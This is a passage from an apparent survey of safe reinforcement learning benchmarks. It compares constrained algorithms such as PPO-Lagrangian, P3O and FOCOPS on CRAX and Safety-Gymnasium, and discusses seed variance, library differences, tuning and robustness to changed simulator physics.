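| PID-Lagrangian | 1 | 19 of 24 (79%) | 1 | 24 of 24 |
| Fixed penalty | 1 | 12 of 24 (50%) | 1 | 12 of 24 |
| Sauté | 1 | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 | 6 of 24 |

P3O won the most cases but exceeded the cost limit of 25 in seven, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only once, with a cost of 25.3. An algorithm that uses its whole cost allowance to earn reward will end close to 25, so small random differences decide whether it counts as safe. The looser limit separates these near misses from real failures. It makes no difference for the fixed penalty and Sauté because their violations were much larger, up to 418 for the fixed penalty on the hardest version of Push.

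Under the looser limit, P3O also leads in only one case. One of its remaining wins is on the hardest version of Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground. P3O won with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, so in practice no safe method solved the task.

The overall ranking depends even more on the choice of tasks. Half of the 24 cases are tasks with walking robots (Velocity, Height, Lift and Pathway, in which a two-legged robot must not step into hazard zones). P3O won seven of these 12 cases and FOCOPS won none. In the other 12 cases, which involve the Point robot or the Reacher arm, FOCOPS won six and P3O won one. FOCOPS hardly learned to walk. On the easiest version of Velocity, its humanoid earned 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. It still met the limit in all 12 walking cases, because a robot that barely moves rarely violates a constraint.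 If CRAX had included more navigation tasks and fewer walking tasks, FOCOPS would probably have come first.

The finding that PPO-Lagrangian reduces cost is more dependable, because it appears in three separate comparisons. Its violations were 97 per cent smaller than PPO's on Safety Gym, it exceeded the limit least often on Safety-Gymnasium's easier navigation environments, and it was safe in 23 of 24 cases on CRAX. In each comparison, it also lost much of the reward on many tasks.

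Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 to check whether it follows the limit. It adapted its cost to the limit on all the tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased the reward.

The starting policy can also affect the results. In another experiment, PPO was first trained without constraints on the hardest level, and safe algorithms then continued training from its policy. On the Reacher task, every safe algorithm tested except FOCOPS ended above the cost limit, so the constrained phase did not reliably undo the unsafe behavior learned in the first phase. The same procedure helped on Pathway, because policies trained with constraints from the start had become too cautious and stayed well below the cost limit.

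### Limits that do not bind

In three of the 24 CRAX cases, PPO met the cost limit without being trained to limit cost. Its average cost was 20.2 on the easiest version of Height, and 15.0 and 21.8 on the two easier versions of Pathway. All seven safe methods also met the limit in these cases, but this is no evidence that their safety mechanisms work.

PPO had the best result in two of the three cases, where its policy was already safe. A constrained algorithm loses reward in these cases only if it is more cautious than necessary. For example, CRPO earned 1,847 on the easiest version of Height, compared with PPO's 5,230. Such cases test whether an algorithm avoids changing a policy that is already safe, but they should not count towards its safety record.

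Leaving them out changes most of the safety percentages only slightly. PPO-Lagrangian goes from 96 to 95 per cent and P3O from 71 to 67. But Sauté drops from 25 to 14 per cent, and its three remaining safe cases are all on the Reacher task.

Whether a limit is binding also depends on the algorithm used to check it. Tomilin and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience as well as new data, on four of the easiest tasks. Without constraints, SAC exceeded the limit on the easiest version of Height, where PPO had stayed within it. The limit was loose only for the kind of policy PPO had found. A better algorithm could make other limits that seem loose binding too.

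In Safety-Gymnasium, PPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 in all 46 single-agent environments, although its cost was only 32.7 in two of the Push environments with Doggo.

### Violations during training

The methods rank differently again when violations during training count. Tomilin and colleagues measured the cumulative violation (the average overshoot relative to the limit) for four methods on the eight easiest tasks. P3O had the highest value on every task except Circle. On the humanoid's Velocity task, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself, so its cost averaged more than 50 over training. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had smaller violations than the standard version on every task where either exceeded the limit, which is the purpose of the PID terms.

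FOCOPS is harder to rank because it was the only one of the four algorithms that never exceeded the limit on the Velocity task yet it learned almost nothing there.

P3O gained reward faster than either Lagrangian method on five of the eight tasks, so a developer who trains in simulation and cares only about the finished policy might prefer it. A developer who has to train on a physical robot would have good reason to choose PID-Lagrangian, even though it performed best in only one case in the main comparison.

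### Learning from camera images

In most of these experiments the policy receives clean numerical observations. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 × 64 pixel images from either a camera on the robot or an external camera pointed at it.

On five of the eight easiest tasks, none of the four methods learned a useful policy from images. PPO, which ignores the constraint, also failed, so the difficulty was in learning the task itself. On the other three tasks, Goal, Push and Circle with the Point robot, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from numerical observations, and still less from the outside view. No method learned to push the block from the outside view.

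Images also made it harder to stay within the cost limit, again most of all with the outside camera, and results varied more between seeds. An algorithm's safety with numerical observations is therefore a poor predictor of its safety with a camera, even when the robot, task and physics stay the same.

### New algorithms in 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce a new algorithm usually include their own comparison. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presented IP3O, a variant of P3O. IP3O keeps P3O's penalty for exceeding the limit and adds a small bonus for staying below it, capped by a setting called α.

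Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with PPO and eight safe algorithms on four velocity tasks, the Goal and Button tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, and a suite built on the Bullet physics engine. The cost limit was 25. IP3O had the smallest total violations on the velocity tasks and the Bullet suite. On Goal and Button, its violations were slightly above those of the best competitor, although the paper describes it as consistently better than the other methods at meeting the constraints there.

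The IP3O experiments used a different α for each suite: 0.5 for the velocity tasks, 0.1 for Safety-Gymnasium and 1.0 for the Bullet suite. When α was lowered to 0.1 for the HalfCheetah and the Humanoid, the robots earned more reward but often broke the limit. The results show that IP3O can perform well after α has been tuned, but not how it would perform on a new task with α chosen in advance.

Their finding that FOCOPS and PCPO struggled to find safe policies for the Ant and the HalfCheetah on the velocity tasks also conflicts with the 2023 comparison. In the results of Ji and colleagues, both algorithms met the same limit of 25 with both robots, with costs between 2.9 and 15.6. A new algorithm's advantage over an older one can therefore depend on how well the older one does in that paper.

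Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for a cause of violations during training. They compared the future cost predicted by the neural networks in CPO and PID-Lagrangian with the actual average over 1,000 episodes, and found that the predictions were consistently too low. An algorithm that minimises a noisy estimate tends to favour actions whose cost the network happens to underestimate, so dangerous actions can look safe. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states the robot has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. They report significantly fewer violations than with existing methods, at a similar return.

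This bias may be one of the approximation errors behind CPO's poor results on Safety Gym. It cannot by itself explain why the Lagrangian methods did better there, because a Lagrangian method showed the same bias.

It is difficult to compare the gains that recent papers report, because the papers define safety differently:

| Paper | What counts as an improvement in safety |
|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues (IP3O, 2025) | Lower average episodic cost relative to a limit of 25 |
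| Gao and colleagues (MICE, 2025) | Fewer constraint violations during training |
| Chemingui and colleagues (SteinGate, 2026) | More episodes within the limit in the last fifth of training |
| *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) | Fewer and smaller violations among the training episodes |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | More test episodes in which every state meets every constraint |

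An algorithm could improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

The four main comparisons and the IP3O experiments all took place in simulation. They can show that an algorithm lowers cost there and how much reward it gives up, but the main comparisons did not test the policies under changed physics. Ji and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their results might not carry over to complex real-world applications, and they left for future work the problem of transferring policies from Safety-Gymnasium to physical robots.

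## Whether the rankings hold up when repeated

In the main comparisons since 2019, each algorithm had three to ten training runs per task, usually with one implementation and one configuration. Changing the random seeds, implementation or configuration can change the rankings.

### Chance differences between training runs

Two runs of the same program with different seeds can produce very different policies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the HalfCheetah task with identical settings, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed enough that a reader would have concluded one algorithm was better if they had been labelled as different algorithms. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was 0.0016. This probably overstates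 the significance of the gap, because the test used data from the whole of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own.

Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range around the average that would contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. It extends in each direction by

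half-width = t × s / √n

where *n* is the number of seeds, *s* is the standard deviation between runs, and *t* is a factor that allows for the difficulty of estimating *s* from a few runs. The factor is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty. For the same *s*, going from three seeds to five halves the interval, while going from ten to twenty shortens it by about a third.

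Tomilin and colleagues measured this effect on CRAX by training all eight methods with 20 seeds on the eight easiest tasks. On average, the half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With three seeds, the interval around an average return of 100 would therefore run from about 60 to 140. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but about 30 per cent on Push, Lift and Pathway. It was still about 30 per cent with 20 seeds on the hardest tasks, where some runs never learned a useful policy.

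A narrow interval can also be wrong. On Push and Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

The CRAX results include an unplanned repetition that shows how this can affect a ranking. A separate study of safety settings reran five methods from the main comparison with the same settings and 500 million steps, but with three seeds instead of ten. The table shows the five methods' returns at the easiest level.

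| Method | Goal, 3 seeds | Goal, 10 seeds | Push, 3 seeds | Push, 10 seeds | Reach, 3 seeds | Reach, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| P3O | 34.5 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 34.6 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| Sauté | 34.6 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 41.7 | 24.8 | 176.6 |

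FOCOPS had the highest return on Goal and Push in both experiments. But on Reach, Sauté came last with three seeds and first with ten, and P3O's return tripled. The number of seeds may not explain the whole difference, since some scores may come from training episodes and others from test episodes. The safety verdict also changed for at least five of the 15 method-task pairs, whose average cost was above 25 in one experiment and below it in the other.

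The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the improvement it is meant to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5 per cent test, the standard approximation is

seeds per algorithm ≈ 16 × (s / difference)²

On Goal, the half-width of 5 per cent with ten seeds implies an *s* of about 7 per cent of the mean, so eight seeds would be enough to detect a 10 per cent improvement. On Push, *s* is about 42 per cent of the mean, and detecting the same improvement would require about 280 seeds. With ten seeds, an experiment on Push can reliably detect only differences of about 50 per cent or more.

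Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment in 2019, which is too few to rank algorithms on most single tasks. Their averages over 18 environments are more reliable because each combines 54 runs. CPO's much larger violations compared with the Lagrangian methods are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small gap between the two Lagrangian methods could be. More seeds would not have corrected for any quirk in the code that affected every run.

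### The same algorithm in different libraries

Ji and colleagues compared SafePO, their own library of algorithms, with older code on ten tasks. The older code included Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI released with Safety Gym, and RL-Safety-Algorithms. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the return relative to PPO, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Algorithm and task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
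|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Humanoid velocity | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid velocity | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| CPO, Button with the Point robot | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Button with the Point robot | 0.27 / 1.29 | 0.21 / 0.92 | 0.04 / 0.87 |

The Humanoid learned almost nothing with either algorithm in Safety Starter Agents, and PPO-Lagrangian did little better there, with a return of 0.07. The cause is therefore probably something the three algorithms share in that library, although testing CPO alone might have suggested that CPO was at fault.

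With FOCOPS, by contrast, the original code had both a higher return and a higher cost than SafePO on all four navigation tasks. On the easier Button task with the Car robot, the return was 0.53 in the original code and 0.04 in SafePO. The cost was 6.02 times the limit in the original and 1.21 times the limit in SafePO, so neither met the limit. The two programs seem to trade off reward and cost differently. A better score does not show that a program follows the published algorithm more faithfully, although Ji and colleagues took SafePO's equal or better results as evidence that its code is correct.

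The choice of library can reverse the order of two algorithms. Ji and colleagues summarised each library's results by dividing average return by average cost. By this ratio, CPO scores higher than TRPO-Lagrangian in SafePO (0.56 against 0.51), but lower in Safety Starter Agents (0.27 against 0.40) and RL-Safety-Algorithms (0.17 against 0.46). CPO's lead in SafePO depends on TRPO-Lagrangian's high cost on the Humanoid task. Without that task, CPO scores 0.48 and TRPO-Lagrangian scores 0.57.

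That one high cost may come from a single bad run. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the results page of another library with some of the same developers, lists an almost identical average cost of 59.6 for TRPO-Lagrangian with the Humanoid, with a standard deviation of 117.4. Five runs would give nearly these figures if four had a cost of 0 and the fifth had a cost of 300.

Even unconstrained algorithms score differently in different libraries. OmniSafe compared its PPO with those of two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the Swimmer velocity task, the average return was 113 for OmniSafe, 38 for Tianshou and 274 for Stable-Baselines3. OmniSafe's PPO had the highest return of the three on the Ant task and the lowest on HalfCheetah. These differences affect the scores of constrained algorithms, because benchmarks often divide their returns by PPO's. A Swimmer policy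 with a return of 60 would score 1.58 relative to Tianshou's PPO and 0.22 relative to Stable-Baselines3's.

P3O, which won more cases than any other method on CRAX, did badly in OmniSafe. On all eight navigation tasks listed there, its average cost was above 25 and its return never exceeded 1.6, whereas PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 13 on two of them. The tasks are not identical, and the CRAX runs were 50 times as long, so the difference may not come from the code. But P3O's success on CRAX does not predict how OmniSafe's version will perform after 10 million steps.

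Papers often leave out the details that cause such differences. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page of the library's documentation, shows one of them:

advantage = (A − ν A_C) / (1 + ν)

Dividing by 1 + ν keeps the policy's training signal from growing with the weight ν, without changing the balance between reward and cost. If ν is 9, an action with a reward advantage of 1 and no extra cost counts as 0.1 with the division and as 1 without it. Two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian can differ on this point. Hardware may also matter, since OmniSafe recommends training on a CPU rather than a GPU to match its published results as closely as possible.

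### Tuning can change the winner

For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues started from PPO settings that other developers had tuned for walking without constraints. They varied one setting at a time on Goal, Push and Reach, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. Lowering PPO's clip setting from 0.3 to 0.1 had the largest effect. This change narrows the range for the probability ratio from 0.7–1.3 to 0.9–1.1, so each update changes the policy less.

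| Method | Push, clip 0.3 | Push, clip 0.1 | Reach, clip 0.3 | Reach, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 31.4 | 81.4 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS (has no clip setting) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 112.9 | 112.9 |

With the lower clip setting, all three PPO-based methods overtook FOCOPS on Push, at costs between 24.9 and 25.9. The highest return FOCOPS reached on Push with any setting was 71.2, after 500 million steps. Three seeds are few for this task, but each of the three methods gained about 50 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The main CRAX comparison used a clip setting of 0.3 throughout, so some of FOCOPS's wins on navigation tasks may be due to badly tuned competitors.

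A comparison can be unfair even when every algorithm uses the same settings. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly a policy is rewarded for keeping its actions random. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 on Push but cut FOCOPS from 50 to 29.

Henderson and colleagues found similar effects without constraints. When they replaced PPO's network of two 64-unit layers with one of 400 and 300 units, its return on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. The policy also changed far more per update with the larger network, with an average KL divergence over 33 times as high. A clip setting that suits one network may therefore be wrong for another.

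The evidence on safety settings is mixed. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that these algorithms are sensitive to the starting value of the weight on cost and to how fast it changes. In the CRAX experiments, making PPO-Lagrangian's weight change ten times as fast raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3 on Reach but only from 24.5 to 25.0 on Goal. Most other changes to the Lagrangian methods' safety settings had little effect on cost. Long training may explain the difference from OmniSafe's experience, since even a slowly changing weight has time to settle over 500 million steps.

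Tuning matters most when a paper presents a more flexible version of an old method. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports better results than both the ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods, and shows that both can be written as special cases of its own controller. With unlimited tuning, the general method could therefore always at least match the other two. To show that it is better in practice, researchers have to give all three the same number of tuning runs.

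### Lagrangian methods at different cost limits

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent study of a single part of these algorithms, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They made 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds per setting and 35 million steps per run. They first trained PPO-Lagrangian with 25 fixed cost weights between 0.1 and 10. They then plotted return against cost for each weight to estimate the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has both a higher return and a lower cost.

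The slope of this curve shows how much return falls as the limit tightens. On Goal with the Point robot, the ordinary Lagrangian method achieved a return of 22.8 under a limit of 25 but only 6.6 under a limit of 10. On Circle, its return was about 42 under both limits. A limit of 25 is therefore not equally difficult on two tasks, even when it is binding on both.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the ordinary and PID versions at two limits per task. The table shows return and cost on the four navigation tasks, all with the Point robot.

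| Task | Ordinary, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Ordinary, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

With a cost limit of 10, the ordinary version stayed within the limit on all four tasks and the PID version on one. With a limit of 25, the ordinary version did so on one task and the PID version on three. Spoor and colleagues concluded that neither version is consistently better and that the result depends on the cost limit.

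Much of this reversal comes from costs only slightly above the limit. If a cost up to 10 per cent above the limit counts as safe, the ordinary version passes all eight tests and the PID version passes five. The differences in return on Circle are also small compared with the variation between seeds. The PID version fails much more clearly on Goal under the stricter limit, where its cost is almost three times the limit, with a standard deviation of only 2.1.

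That failure may be due to the settings, because the name "PID-Lagrangian" covers controllers with very different gains. Spoor and colleagues set the derivative gain to zero and used a ratio of proportional to integral gain of 1. That ratio was 10 in the Car Goal experiment of *Saute RL* and 1,000 on CRAX.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported that PID-Lagrangian had the best results on Safety Gym up to then and was less sensitive to settings. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal, PID-Lagrangian had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but 1 per cent of its episodes had costs above 83, against 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. There is stronger evidence that PID-Lagrangian makes training smoother. Ji and colleagues found that it was strongly unsafe less often than PPO-Lagrangian, which is consistent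 with its smaller overshoots on CRAX.

### What faster simulation makes affordable

Researchers have often used few seeds because each run took a lot of computation. Ray and colleagues called training on all 18 of their environments "computationally taxing" and recommended six of them for teams with small budgets. Four of the six use the Point robot and only one uses Doggo, the robot on which CPO had failed worst, so the smaller set would probably make CPO look safer than the full set would.

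Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on one machine with a 72-core processor and an H100 graphics processor. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few parallel copies of a task, but it levelled off between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with the Humanoid and about a million on the other two tasks. They report that their full set of experiments took two weeks on the graphics processor and would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

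The main comparison accounts for most of the estimated year of computing. Eight methods, 24 cases and ten seeds make 1,920 runs, or 960 billion steps. That takes 11 days at a million steps per second and about 18 months at 20,000, so a year is, if anything, a low estimate for a single machine.

Large studies are possible on ordinary processors if the runs are shorter. Spoor and colleagues used about 57,000 core-hours to run 87 billion steps. CRAX could simulate that many steps in about a day at its top speed. A laboratory could then repeat the study with new seeds, or tune every baseline before comparing it with a new algorithm.

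A faster simulator is a new implementation and may have its own errors. Tomilin and colleagues checked CRAX against Safety-Gymnasium by training PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in both, with ten seeds. The agents in both reached a return of about 3,000 with costs close to the limit of 25. Training took about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and costs exceeded the limit by less in CRAX during training. The cause of these differences is unclear because the two set-ups compute contacts differently, use different networks and restrict torques in different ways. The test also covers only one task, and the CRAX navigation tasks are deliberately harder than the originals.

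### When to believe a claimed improvement

A claim that a new algorithm is safer or earns more reward is credible if it meets the following conditions:

- The improvement is large compared with the variation between seeds. Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum, and tasks on which some runs fail need more. The researchers report all runs, since Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged only the best few.
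- The older algorithms perform about as well as they did in their original code.
- Every algorithm received the same amount of tuning, including settings unrelated to safety, and the final comparison used new seeds.
- The order stays the same at several cost limits and does not depend on whether a cost is 24.9 or 25.1.
- Another team obtains the same order with its own program.

The claim that PPO-Lagrangian greatly reduces PPO's cost comes close to meeting all five, because the effect is large and appears in several independently written programs. The claim that FOCOPS is the best method for navigation does not, because changing one PPO setting removed its lead. Nobody has yet done the repetitions needed to confirm or reject most of the small gains in recent papers.

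## Tests in simulators with changed physics

More seeds and better tuning make a comparison more reliable, but they don't show whether a policy depends on the physics it trained under. An easy way to check is to train the policy with one mass or friction value, run it with another, and compare the costs. This test stands in for sim-to-real transfer, in which the policy runs on a physical robot. It does so well only if the changes resemble the differences between the simulator and the robot.

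### How a MuJoCo task differs from a machine

| Part of the system | In a typical MuJoCo task | On a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Masses, lengths and joint friction have fixed values | Values differ between copies of the robot and change with wear and load |
| Contact | Slightly soft surfaces with constant friction | Friction and firmness vary from one step to the next |
| Motors | Each joint receives exactly the torque the policy requests | Motors respond late, lose torque in the gears and weaken when hot |
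| Timing | The simulation waits while the policy computes an action | The robot keeps moving |
| Sensors | Exact positions and velocities | Noise, drift and missing readings |
| Hazards | A separate, labelled reading for each kind of hazard | The robot has to recognise hazards |

Any of these differences could make a safe policy unsafe. At 2.6 metres per second, for example, the Ant covers 13 centimetres in the 0.05 seconds between actions. If a real robot needs that long to sense and compute, a policy that learned to turn 10 centimetres before a hazard will start turning only after the robot has entered it.

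### Soft contacts and creeping feet

According to MuJoCo's documentation, a single soft contact approximately follows the rule

a₁ + w (b v + k r) = (1 − w) a₀

Here a₀ is the acceleration the foot would have without the contact force, and a₁ is its acceleration with it. The gap between foot and floor is *r*, which is negative when they overlap, and *v* is the speed at which the gap changes. The designer of the task can set the damping *b*, the stiffness *k* and the firmness *w*, a number between 0 and 1. For a foot at rest, a₁ and *v* are 0, so

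r = (1 − w) a₀ / (w k)

Gravity makes a₀ negative, so the foot always rests slightly inside the floor.

Friction follows the same rule without the stiffness term, so if a leg pushes backwards with a steady force, its foot slides at a small constant speed of (1 − w) a₀ / (w b), even when friction should be strong enough to hold it. The documentation describes this slip and an extra calculation that suppresses it, which is off by default. MuJoCo also uses the same friction coefficient for resting and sliding surfaces, whereas many real materials grip better before they start to slide.

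The policy learns its gait in a simulator where the robot's feet slip slowly against the floor. On a floor with more grip, the same torques might carry the robot slightly farther with each step, so a robot already running close to a speed limit could exceed it.

### A robot just below the speed limit

The Ant's speed limit in Safety-Gymnasium is 2.62 metres per second. A policy that runs at a steady 2.60 has no cost. Suppose that a real robot's joints have less friction than the simulated ones, and the same policy runs 3 per cent faster:

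2.60 × 1.03 = 2.678 metres per second

The robot now incurs a cost at each of the 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,000, which is 40 times the usual limit of 25. A 0.8 per cent increase in speed would have been enough to break the speed limit. The return also rises by about 2 per cent, so an engineer who watched only the reward would see an improvement.

In real gaits, speed varies from step to step, so the cost rises less abruptly. With a standard deviation of 0.01 metres per second, a policy that averages 2.60 exceeds the speed limit in about 23 steps per episode. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the policy must average no more than 2.52 to stay within the cost limit, and running 3 per cent faster raises its cost to about 330.

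Constrained algorithms push policies towards the cost limit, because a policy gains nothing by staying below it. Training therefore tends to use up the margin that could have absorbed extra cost caused by errors in the simulated physics.

Lowering the cost limit hardly helps in this example. With a standard deviation of 0.01, cutting the cost limit from 25 to 1 reduces the average speed only from 2.60 to 2.59, and a robot that runs 3 per cent faster still exceeds the speed limit at practically every step. Lowering the speed limit during training is more effective. A policy trained with a limit of 2.50 might run at 2.48 in the simulator and at 2.55 on the real robot, losing about 3 per cent of the return. But the engineer has to know roughly how large the error will be. In a navigation task, it is also less obvious whether to enlarge the hazards, slow the robot down or do both.

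### Training for the worst case

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) studied how changing the physics after training affects a policy's ability to meet constraints, which to their knowledge nobody had yet investigated. They trained an ordinary constrained algorithm on ten MuJoCo tasks, using a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, until it met its cost limits on average. They then changed properties such as the pole's length. Larger changes made the policies exceed their limits by more and earn less reward.

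Their remedy replaces the usual problem with

maximise over π: min over p in P of J(π, p)

subject to: max over p in P of J_C(π, p) ≤ d

where *P* is a set of possible physics models. The policy has to meet the cost limit under the model that is worst for cost, and it is judged by its return under the model that is worst for reward. During training, the robot moves only in the original simulator. At each step, however, the program also computes where the same action would have led in three altered copies. The networks that predict future reward and cost then learn from the worst of these outcomes.

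Mankowitz and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, with five seeds and nine or ten unseen variations of each task. They built it on two existing algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. In the table, the overshoot is the average cost above the limit, counted as 0 when a policy meets the limit.

| What the training makes robust | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
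| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the return robust did almost nothing for safety, so a policy that keeps earning reward under new physics may still become dangerous. Making both the return and the constraint robust cut the overshoot by almost half and gave the highest return. The resulting policies were still far from safe, because their overshoot of 0.10 was about as large as the limits listed for these tasks, 0.1 and 0.115. On one walker task, the robust policies stayed well below the limit, which the researchers saw as a sign of excessive caution.

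The test variations were also fairly easy to prepare for. For example, an agent trained with three pole lengths was tested on nine others. The researchers chose both sets by hand, which they describe as common practice.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) extends CPO, whose original bound covers only one environment, to the worst case over a chosen set of physics models. The robust version has guarantees on the worst-case return and constraint violation within that set at every update, but its practical implementation relies on an approximation.

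As, Qu and colleagues (2025) write in *SPiDR* that robust methods with safety guarantees are difficult to scale. Domain randomization, which trains a policy over many variations of the physics, is more practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. One possible reason is that an ordinary cost limit applies to the average over all variations. A policy can meet that limit despite a very high cost under a few variations, and the real robot may resemble one of those. *SPiDR* keeps the randomization and adds the uncertainty about the real physics to the safety constraint.

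### Changing the mass and friction of a Safety-Gymnasium robot

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained the Point robot to move around safely, without a goal, in three Safety-Gymnasium scenes. They then scaled the robot's mass and friction by eight factors each, from 0.5 to 1.5, and measured the cost under all 64 combinations.

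To prepare the policies, they disturbed the robot's actions during training:

action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × disturbance

The disturbance was either random noise or the output of an opponent trained to increase the cost. The reasoning is that a wrong mass or friction value changes the effect of an action, so a policy that copes with disturbed actions should also cope with altered physics. The table shows some of the results for random noise, listing the cost under the worst combination and then the average over all 64.

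| Noise level α | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards, eight vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 / 316.7 | 862.6 / 268.6 | 536.9 / 89.3 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 / 438.1 | 842.8 / 179.2 | 89.7 / 34.2 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91.3 / 21.5 | 286.2 / 126.5 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 95.7 / 18.1 | 859.0 / 168.2 |

Most policies were safe under the original physics, but those trained without disturbances had worst-case costs above 500 in every scene. Of the 36 policies trained with random or adversarial disturbances, 27 had a lower worst-case cost than the policy trained without them for the same scene. But only two of the 36 stayed within their cost limit under every combination, both in the scene with a single hazard.

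A higher noise level of 0.29 worked well in the two simpler scenes but raised the worst-case cost in the most crowded one from 537 to 859. Zubia and colleagues warn that they trained only one batch of policies, which is too few to compare noise levels.

Zubia and colleagues also used the policies as guides for new agents learning to reach a goal under altered physics. The guide takes over after the new agent incurs a cost. In the single-hazard scene, the guide trained with a noise level of 0.29 was safe by itself under all 64 combinations. Yet under the worst combination, it almost tripled the excess cost of a new agent with random actions at the start of training, compared with the same agent alone. For an agent with deterministic actions, the same guide reduced the excess cost by at least 63 per cent. They point out that a policy that does nothing is often safe under any physics, but a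 new agent can't learn anything useful from it.

Their best example comes from the scene with five hazards, where they raised the mass by half and halved the friction. With a guide trained on noisy actions, the new agent had almost no excess cost from the start. They picked this combination because it was hard for the average guide, but it was apparently not the hardest for this one. In their full results, the same guide did clearly worse under some other combination with both types of agent.

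### Noise and pushes

Another kind of test disturbs the robot while it runs instead of changing its properties. The *safe-control-gym* suite (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) supports both kinds. It simulates a pole on a cart and simple quadrotors in the Bullet physics engine. Researchers can vary the masses and lengths, add noise to the policy's actions or observations, and apply outside forces that imitate wind.

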